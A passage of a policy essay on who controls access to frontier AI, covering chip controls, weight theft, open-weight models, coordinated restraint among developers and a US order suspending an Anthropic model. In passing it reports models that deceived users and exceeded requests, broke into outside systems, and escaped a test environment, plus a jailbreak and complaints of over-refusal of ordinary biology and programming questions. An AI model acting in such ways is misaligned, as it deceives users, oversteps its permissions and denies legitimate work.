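Serving models to users is easier to move to weaker chips than training, because each copy of a model can run on its own small group of chips. DeepSeek said in December that the Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Serving users on Huawei chips also frees Nvidia capacity for training. The company reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia (Hart,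 *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, 2026). If each chip is equivalent to half an H100, together they would roughly match Horinger's computing power.

Developers can also reduce the computing power they need. In November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large. If that is true, the same chips can serve several times as many users.

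### Stolen weights

The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the most thorough public assessment of the risk that models will be stolen. It identifies 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing employees to breaking into the building, and defines five levels of security. A developer at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, while one at the fifth could withstand the best-resourced governments. The researchers thought no developer could yet withstand attacks from those governments.

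The large size of model weights makes them somewhat easier to protect. If a developer limits the data leaving its secure machines to one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte of weights takes more than 11 days, which gives staff time to notice. Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in 2025, but said its security standard at the time was not meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

No developer has publicly confirmed that anyone stole a frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that theft is rare, because a government that stole weights would have good reason to hide the theft. Weights have leaked at least once. In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and somebody posted them online within about a week.

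### Whether chokepoints provoke substitutes

Each of these routes takes effort, and some people argue that companies and governments give customers a reason to make that effort by refusing to serve them. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, supplied much of the theory behind this argument. It starts from the observation that economic networks tend to form around a few hubs. A bank joins SWIFT, the messaging system for international payments, because other banks already use it, and each new member gives other banks more reason to join.

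A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions, and Iran found it much harder to get paid for its oil. In AI, know-your-customer checks rely on the power to watch, and refusals of service rely on the power to cut off. Refusing customers can weaken monitoring, because a cloud company can't monitor them once they move to another provider.

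Farrell and Newman also expected countries to try to reduce their exposure after seeing a hub used against someone. Whether they succeed depends on how expensive it is to leave. As a simple rule, a customer should leave when the chance of a cut-off multiplied by the resulting loss exceeds the extra cost of the alternative. Suppose losing access to a closed model would cost a business $10 million, and running an open-weight model instead costs an extra $300,000 a year. If the business puts the yearly chance of losing access at 1 percent, its expected loss is $100,000 a year and it stays. If it then sees another company lose access to its model overnight and raises its estimate to 5 percent, the expected loss rises to $500,000 and it has good reason to leave.

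Outside AI, efforts to get around a cutoff have had mixed results. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, European governments set up a payment channel called INSTEX to keep some trade with Iran going. It completed one transaction and closed in 2023. Japan had partial success after China interrupted its supply of rare earths in 2010. By investing in foreign mines and using less of the material, it cut China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the following decade.

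Chinese chip investment fits the theory's prediction about how hard excluded actors will try better than any prediction about whether they will succeed. Hart reports planned investment of $532 billion over five years and a government target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing by 2030. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second, so if officials count operations as Nvidia does for the H100, the target equals about 10 million H100s. If all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 ran at the speed of the Ascend 950, they would equal about 750,000 H100s.

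The controls probably sped up a policy that China would have pursued anyway, though it is hard to say by how much. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, five years before the United States began cutting Huawei off from American technology. But in 2024 the government put 344 billion yuan into the fund's third phase, about as much as in the first two combined. After four years of the controls, China's chips are still about four years behind, because lithography is the hardest part of the supply chain to replace and the part that the controls restrict most.

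Refusing customers can also weaken a gatekeeper's control if they stop wanting what it sells. Hart reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when they could get a licence. Yet Chinese developers were renting foreign computing equivalent to about a million H100s this year, so many of them evidently still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

Open-weight models are a much cheaper substitute, so the theory predicts that customers will adopt them more readily. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, announced GLM-5.2 in June 2026, a day after a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models. He said that nobody should be able to revoke access to frontier AI, and he timed the model's release for 5:21, the minute Anthropic had received the order. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* concludes that open weights used to attract customers because they were cheap and easy to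 customise, and that developers can now sell them as a secure supply.

The promise was not quite true when Tang made it, because Z.ai had not yet published the weights, so customers could use the model only on the company's servers. Even after publication, only businesses that own enough chips to run the model have access that no government can cut off remotely. The Context therefore suggests keeping an open-weight model as a backup, even a somewhat less capable one. There is little public evidence yet about how many businesses have done so.

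Chip controls may also encourage developers to publish weights. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other companies serve the model on machines they have already bought. He does not think the controls fully explain why Chinese developers publish, and Meta popularised the practice without facing such a shortage. But if he is even partly right, a policy that keeps chips from Chinese developers also gives them a reason to release models that nobody can recall.

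Moonshot and Z.ai both expect longer delays in 2027 than in 2026, because the United States has begun to close several routes at once. So far, this is evidence against the prediction, based on the comparison with party gatekeeping, that a refusal would set excluded developers back less each year as they found other suppliers. The prediction could still come true if Huawei's production grows as planned, or if the government loosens the rules again.

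### Who can use these routes

Large companies and governments can use all of these routes, though few have the staff and money to use them well. A national chip industry costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and even the smuggling cases in court involve hundreds of millions. Distillation costs far less, but it helps only those who already have a good model and know how to train it further, so a ransomware gang with thirteen rented chips would gain little from millions of Claude's answers about programming.

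An excluded gang can download models that larger actors release. The security firm Graphistry suspects that Z.ai distilled its open-source model GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Z.ai did not respond to the suggestion. If Graphistry is right, abilities that two American companies tried to restrict became available to anyone within months, without most of the safeguards.

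Within about a week of GLM-5.3's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its remaining restrictions. Criminals used to buy stolen account credentials or specially made malicious models from one another, and they can now build their own tools from the downloaded model. In June, two months before the release, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that much of the AI-written malware in circulation was still poor because most criminals lacked the skill to use the models well.

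Measures against Chinese developers can therefore protect hospitals from criminals who have never tried to buy a restricted chip. If the measures delay Z.ai's publication of GLM-5.5 by four months, criminals get its new capabilities four months later. But the measures don't affect models that developers have already published.

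## Whether rival companies will keep refusing together

A criminal group that downloads its models needs only one developer to publish a dangerous model, however careful the others are. If each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of publishing one in a given period, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5 percent, that chance is about 23 percent with five developers and 64 percent with twenty.

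Time has the same effect as extra suppliers. Five suppliers that each face the decision four times make twenty decisions, so the chance of at least one release is again 64 percent. To keep it under 10 percent, each supplier would have to keep its chance of releasing to about 0.5 percent per decision. Suppliers therefore need much more discipline to hold back for years than for a few months.

An average of 5 percent can also hide large differences between suppliers, in which case extra caution at the most careful ones achieves little. Suppose four suppliers each have a 1 percent chance of releasing the capability and a fifth has a 21 percent chance. The chance of at least one release is then 24 percent. Halving the fifth supplier's chance would reduce this to 14 percent, while eliminating the risk at the other four would reduce it only to 21 percent.

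### Decisions that are linked

Companies in the same industry follow the same news, compete for the same staff and depend on many of the same investors, so their decisions are unlikely to be independent. The table keeps each supplier's average chance at 5 percent and changes only how closely their decisions are linked.

| How suppliers decide | Five suppliers, one period | Twenty suppliers, one period | Five suppliers, ten periods |
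|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| Under shared pressure | 14% | 26% | 77% |
| Always alike | 5% | 5% | 40% |

The middle row assumes that nine out of ten periods are calm, and that each supplier has a 1 percent chance of release in a calm period. In the remaining periods, something that affects all the suppliers, such as a funding slump, raises each supplier's chance to 41 percent.

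The overall risk is lower if suppliers tend to lapse at the same time, because the criminal group gains no more from several simultaneous lapses than from one. But in the bad period, the chance that at least one of the five lapses is 93 percent. Years of good behaviour in calm periods would therefore be weak evidence of how companies would behave under pressure.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even companies that cared only about the public good would release too much if each relied on its own judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why with a simple model. Each company estimates the value of a release, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Since any company can act alone, the most optimistic one decides, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. The winner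 of an auction tends to overpay for the same reason.

Suppose that publishing a certain model would do one unit of net harm, and that companies' errors in estimating its effect follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit. Each company then has a 16 percent chance of mistakenly thinking that publication would do good. Even if no company is greedy or careless, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50 percent with four companies and 97 percent with twenty. If commercial interest also raised every company's estimate of the net benefit by half a unit, the chance for five companies would rise from 58 percent to 84 percent.

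As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose that each company allow for the possibility that it is the most optimistic. If the true value of releases also varies with a standard deviation of one unit around zero, each of four companies should release only when its estimate exceeds one unit. That rule would cut the chance of the harmful release from about 50 percent to 9 percent. A release that would do one unit of good would still happen 94 percent of the time, because only one company needs to approve it. But if one company ignored the rule, the chance of the harmful release would rise to 21 percent.

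Companies could also compare their evidence before deciding. This helps when they disagree because they know different things, though Bostrom and colleagues warn that people often still disagree after sharing everything they can. The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one company can block a project, so an overly pessimistic supplier of lithography machines could stop something useful.

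One of their historical examples is the design of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew it, and each kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought the secrecy was harmful, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. The four governments agreed on secrecy, but they could not bind a fifth party that disagreed.

Other cases make unilateral action look better. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. People who broke with general opinion have often been right. But a developer cannot recall published weights, whereas someone who starts an unpopular business can usually close it.

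Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks institutions often manage it. A researcher who is too optimistic about a new drug does little harm, because later trials will probably catch the mistake. The curse matters most where no such checks exist, and Armstrong gives future AI as an example. On this view, the companies' own restraint matters more when others do less to check their decisions.

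### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company reasoned that, given the competition, holding back regardless of what others did would not make the world safer.

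Anthropic's old policy had an exception under which it might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without adequate ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. Mowshowitz reads the new policy to mean that Anthropic is willing to reach that level first unless its rivals have explicitly agreed to hold back.

Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change at Anthropic, argues that nobody yet knows enough to choose binding commitments well. Sam Bowman, a researcher there, says the company had expected more progress on policy and coordination by now. Oliver Habryka, a critic, agrees that the old policy was unworkable but thinks the company should answer for breaking a promise that had earned it trust. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

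The revision also changes how one company's decision affects the others. A company that promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do can keep that promise even if one of them doesn't pause, but if every company's restraint depends on everyone else's, the first lapse removes the others' reason to continue. Mowshowitz adds that other companies will be less willing to make sacrifices for safety after seeing Anthropic withdraw.

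Still, Anthropic's original policy influenced its competitors OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which wrote similar frameworks. Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, later adopted the idea. Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period.

### Pauses and cancelled releases

OpenAI paused first, in August 2026. It slowed the release of its upcoming model, Astra, and paused some other work, saying it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published a risk report arguing that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

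Anthropic later disclosed that it had also paused some work after its models broke into outside systems during tests. It stopped its most dangerous reinforcement learning for several weeks. In this stage of training, models practise tasks and get rewards for success. OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning was to last two weeks. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related teams. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic had since resumed most of its work with new safeguards.

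OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, weeks after announcing the pause. It was preparing a successor for October, GPT-6.1 Astra, and expected it to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release that model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking back with them (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

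OpenAI's decision to hold back a finished model was costly, which makes it better evidence of restraint than a promise about future models. But OpenAI was responding to the model's own behaviour. A model that deceives its users is a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. A company would find it harder to withhold a reliable model to keep criminals from using it.

Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" is weaker evidence. It appeared more powerful than Mythos, then the company's best model, and Anthropic said it had no plans to release it. But Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to sell. Staff were using it heavily for programming and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Keeping such a model inside the company denies it to criminals, but the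 company can still use it to build the next one faster.

### What Anthropic's delay achieves

In November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. More than 100 technical staff moved from advancing the company's models to safety work (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that he might extend it if the company had not made enough progress by January (CyberScoop 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

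Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). That closeness also limits how long one company can delay a dangerous capability by waiting alone. Suppose Anthropic would reach the capability in March and its nearest rival in May. A six-week wait by Anthropic would delay the capability's arrival by six weeks, but a six-month wait would delay it by only two months, because the rival would still get there in May. A company that is already behind does not delay the capability's arrival by waiting, unless others copy it.

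Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, think even six weeks overstates the effect. They estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they suspect their model slightly underestimates this effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate is so small mainly because Anthropic's other research would continue while pre-training was delayed.

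They expect more from another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop later ones. If the wait applied throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result does not independently support its forecasts. Nobody can check such models against past cases, so the exact numbers deserve little confidence. But their explanation for the short delay makes sense, because researchers who cannot use the newest model can carry on with one that is only slightly worse.

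Amodei argued in his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that AI companies needed to slow down so that safety work could keep up. Gould and Bostock quote his hope that this would gain an extra year or two. None of Anthropic's voluntary measures gains nearly that much time, but they could still reduce misuse if the company uses the time they do gain to protect its weights and improve its filters.

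### Whether restraint spreads

Amodei thinks companies can lead one another to behave better, which he calls a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

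Others also think staff influence how cautious a company is. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused in August. If researchers at all the leading companies want caution and can easily change jobs, their employers will tend to become more cautious together. This pressure works only on companies that need to hire from the same pool of researchers, which probably excludes many developers abroad.

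Investors did not immediately punish Anthropic either. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November. When it announced the delay eleven days later, its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading (Parekh, 2026, citing Reuters). One morning's trading is poor evidence of how investors would react to a year-long delay, especially if customers left for a competitor.

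Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to do the same. Amodei concedes that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field, but thinks it also gives Anthropic more influence over the other companies. Both effects are plausible. Mowshowitz rejects this tradeoff mainly because he thinks even the best safety practices in the industry are far from adequate.

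### Limits adopted by Chinese developers

Leading American companies have reputations to protect and are within easy reach of governments. Their restraint would matter much less if developers of open-weight models did not show the same restraint. Two Chinese developers adopted their own precautions in 2026, but both then published their models' weights.

In August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people used or modified the model after release. The model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, has since shown about 410,000 downloads in a month and lists 37 compressed versions, which generally need less memory to run.

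Z.ai says the model's hacking ability grew faster than it expected. In ExploitGym, another test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, compared with 39 for its predecessor. But Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise. The company was therefore surprised by the size of an improvement it had at least partly sought, and its response was a very short delay.

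Moonshot instead gave up some of its model's ability by cutting material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the published version solved 81 percent. Constantin reports that the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3 percent. The published version failed twice as many tasks as the other version but kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3.

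A competing open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, offset part of even that reduction by solving 85.7 percent of the same test. An attacker who wanted the best of these downloadable models would choose DeepSeek's, so Moonshot's decision lowered the best score available to that attacker from 90.5 percent to 85.7 percent, about half the reduction in Moonshot's own model. The attacker would have lost more if DeepSeek had also cut its model's ability. This is a small-scale example of the unilateralist's curse, although the models might rank differently on another test.

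Removing training data is probably harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because an attacker must find suitable material and teach it to the model, not just change the model's behaviour. That would still cost far less than building a new model. AISI found that even the reduced version was about as good at hacking as a closed model from June.

Both cases suggest that some companies outside the United States will accept limits on misuse, though neither developer had to give up much. Moonshot may also have wanted to calm US officials, who had accused it of using banned chips and threatened sanctions. If that was its reason, it may drop the limits once the threat passes.

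The two cases also show that it is wrong to assume a 5 percent chance of release for these companies. Moonshot and Z.ai publish most of their flagship models, so the chance that at least one of them publishes a more capable model within a year is close to 100 percent. They might still limit such a model's hacking ability and give defenders more time to prepare for it. A useful test of whether rivals will refuse together would be a case in which one of these companies finished a model, judged it too dangerous and never published it, while its competitors did the same with theirs.

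### Whether competitors may agree to hold back

Competitors could reduce the risk by deciding together, but this could violate American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. A good motive is not always a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

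On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow development. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country, and say slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs date the agreement mainly to 12 September. That day, Amodei published his first essay on slowing down, and leaders of the other three companies publicly supported it within hours.

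The plaintiffs also cite *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by employees of AI companies, which now has 1,386 signatories. It describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its progress. The signatories presented this as a reason for the government to help, but the plaintiffs treat it as an early sign of collusion.

Public support for a competitor's essay may not amount to an agreement. American courts generally require more than evidence that companies behaved alike. The plaintiffs also do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Soon after they sued, OpenAI paused training on its own for a second time because its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, Fortune reported.

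Amodei had expected this difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting to reassure the public. Republican Senator Josh Hawley had told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

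Regulators could explain what existing law allows without granting an exemption. Companies can probably exchange evidence about stolen accounts or new kinds of attack and then decide separately what to sell. A shared list of customers to refuse would carry more legal risk, and a joint schedule for releasing models even more. But the unilateralist's curse is strongest when companies decide separately. A law that imposed the same limits on every company would avoid this problem, because the companies would not need to agree with one another.

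An American waiver would also do nothing about foreign developers. Suppose ten suppliers, five American and five foreign, each have an independent 5 percent chance of releasing a dangerous capability. The chance of at least one release is 40 percent. If the American companies all kept an agreement to hold back, the chance would still be 23 percent.

### Refusals by compute providers

Cloud companies have cut off customers over the harm those customers might do, although the best-known cases did not involve frontier AI developers. In January 2021, after a mob attacked the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler for failing to remove posts encouraging violence. Parler sued, partly under antitrust law, but a judge declined to make Amazon restore the service. Parler was back online with a smaller host about five weeks after Amazon dropped it.

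In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by an Israeli military intelligence unit. *The Guardian* had reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. According to the newspaper, the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

These cases fit the prediction, drawn from party gatekeeping, that a customer refused by one company will soon find another supplier. But both customers wanted ordinary cloud services that many companies sell. A developer that lost 30,000 advanced chips would struggle much more to replace them within five weeks, so a refusal by a large compute provider could do more damage than Amazon's did to Parler.

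Refusing a large developer would also cost the provider more. At $3 an hour per chip, renting out 30,000 H100s for three months brings in about $194 million. Many developers are long-term customers, and some are partly owned by the cloud companies that supply them. A criminal group that rents 40 chips for two days pays less than $6,000, so a provider would lose almost nothing by turning it away, but would have difficulty noticing it. Providers therefore have the strongest financial reasons to keep the customers they can most easily identify.

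## Who can overrule the companies, and on what authority

A company may have to stop serving its customers if a government orders it to, even when it has every financial reason to continue. The US government gave Anthropic such an order in June 2026, three days after the company began selling its newest model.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 worldwide on 9 June. A smaller group of customers had Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

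The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that day. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to do this to be sure of complying. Complying was difficult mainly because a developer rarely knows who is behind a request. Suppose an American bank has built Fable 5 into a tool that 1,000 employees use, 50 of them foreign nationals. Anthropic sees requests from one account, and software may send some of them automatically. Under US export rules, giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology can count as an export even if that employee works in New York. The bank would have to check the nationality of all 1,000 employees before Anthropic could safely turn the tool back on.

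According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which it described as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It reviewed a demonstration and found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a more alarming account of what seems to be the same event. It reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, had used Fable 5 to get information on carrying out a cyberattack.

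Both descriptions could be accurate, because a flaw has to be found before it can be repaired or exploited. The descriptions differ on how much Fable 5 added to what attackers already had. Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, and that if every model were withdrawn over a narrow one, nearly all new releases would stop. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials overreacted or knew of something worse.

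The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that negotiations had made "significant progress". On 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, the government lifted the controls on both models. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it blocked some security questions and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also committed to working with the government on standards for assessing models' security.

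The new safeguard, which passes questions to Opus 4.8, is odd because Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaw and build an attack from it. If Anthropic was right, the safeguard would not have prevented the incident that led to the order, though it might prevent more difficult attacks.

### A recall that works, and who can order it

In under seven hours, Anthropic withdrew a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. No developer can do that with published weights. For anyone worried about reckless actors, the ability to withdraw a model is the best argument for keeping models closed. Some members of Congress want developers to keep this ability. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers with the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH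 FOR AI* (2026).

Anthropic did not make the decision to use its switch in June, and disagreed with it. Any official who can give the company a binding order can make it use the switch. The technical steps would be the same whether the official wanted to stop an attack on hospitals or punish a company that had offended the president.

The comparison with party gatekeeping suggested that a government might take away companies' veto by forcing them to serve someone they wanted to refuse. In June, Anthropic instead lost the power to serve customers it considered safe. Control over AI passed from the company to the government rather than eroding, since access became harder to get.

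OpenAI showed the US government its GPT-5.6 models before releasing them widely in July, and an article from DeepLearning.AI describes this preview as mandatory. In *Locked Down*, an essay on the government's growing role in AI, the policy writer Anton Leicht predicts that no sensible developer will again release a frontier model without first asking the government.

### The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions

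Four months before the June order, another part of the same government, the Pentagon, had wanted Anthropic to allow more. It asked for a version of the company's model without the safeguards against use in mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Anthropic declined. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using the company's products, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts.

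Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is mixed evidence about whether a company can refuse a powerful customer. Anthropic did not hand over the model, and the Pentagon responded by ending its purchases. But the designation also cost Anthropic the business of companies that work with the Pentagon, a much heavier penalty than losing one customer. A developer that depended more on military contracts might have given in. One refusal under one administration is also weak evidence about whether companies could keep refusing under several.

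The two disputes make it hard to rely on the government as an extra safeguard. It pressed the same company to loosen its restrictions in February and to tighten them in June. Officials had security reasons both times, but someone who thinks autonomous weapons are a reckless use of AI would say the company was more careful than the government in February.

### What gives a gatekeeper the right to refuse

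Party leaders kept the legal power to choose candidates after they lost the moral authority to use it. A gatekeeper has this authority, called legitimacy, when people accept its right to decide even if they dislike a particular decision. People are more likely to accept a decision if they consented to the arrangement, could read the rules beforehand, can appeal, and can remove or penalise whoever decides badly.

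AI companies have the consent of their customers, but not of everyone their decisions affect. A hospital that buys access to Claude agrees to Anthropic's terms and can switch to another provider. Its patients have not agreed to anything, though they suffer if the company lets a criminal group use the model. People in countries where Anthropic does not sell have not agreed either. The hospital's freedom to switch also means less if only two or three companies offer a model good enough to check its software.

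Leading developers also publish their rules, but they write those rules themselves and can change them, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise to pause. Some rules suit the company that wrote them. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a restriction that weakened its answers to questions about how to build powerful AI models, which could slow both dangerous research and Anthropic's competitors.

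The means of appeal are even weaker. After Fable 5 returned in July, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and ordinary programming tasks. Anthropic replied that it would try over the coming weeks to distinguish misuse from legitimate requests more accurately. A researcher with a deadline could complain only to the company. Customers can sue, but a judge may decline to restore the service, as one did after Amazon dropped Parler.

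The companies answer to their boards and investors, and voters cannot remove them. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether AI companies keep their own safety commitments. The groups asked for standards that the government sets and enforces.

The groups also wrote that leading companies had broken the public's trust "time and again", but they cited no survey. A poll by the newsletter Transformer found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. The poll is not a good measure of trust in gatekeepers, because people could want slower progress and still prefer that a company, not a government agency, decide who may use a model.

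The government has a better claim to consent, because voters elected the president whose officials issued the June order. Voters can also remove his party, though they can hardly judge a decision whose reasons are secret. The government did worse than the company on the other two tests. There was no published standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would withdraw a model, and Anthropic got its models back by negotiating for 18 days. Anthropic said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

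### Promises and private inspectors

The lightest proposed remedy leaves decisions with the companies. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to put controls on their frontier models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and have a committee of independent board members oversee the whole process. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement creates no new legal requirements.

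Trump called it "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only a start, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In December the companies set deadlines of 31 December for forming their internal teams and hiring auditors, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards in place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

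An auditor under this arrangement could find a model dangerous, but only the company could withhold it. The four commitments concern how a company controls its models and have little to do with which customers it accepts. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud companies, did not sign, so the accord leaves out most of the compute providers that might refuse to serve a reckless developer.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a way to give companies a reason to accept outside judgement. The government would license several private bodies to certify developers that met a higher standard of care. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers did with its models. Developers could choose whether to take part and which body to use. Ball thinks competing private bodies would adapt faster than a single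 government regulator, and includes safeguards to keep them from competing to be the most lenient.

If a private body offered certified developers protection from lawsuits, the number that joined would depend on how much they feared being sued. A developer that saw a 2 percent chance each year of losing a $1 billion case over a customer's misuse would value protection at about $20 million a year, and might accept strict inspections to get it. If courts rarely blamed developers and the chance was 0.1 percent, protection would be worth $1 million a year, and the developer might not bother. A company that was refused certification could still release its model and take the legal risk.

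### Binding powers over developers

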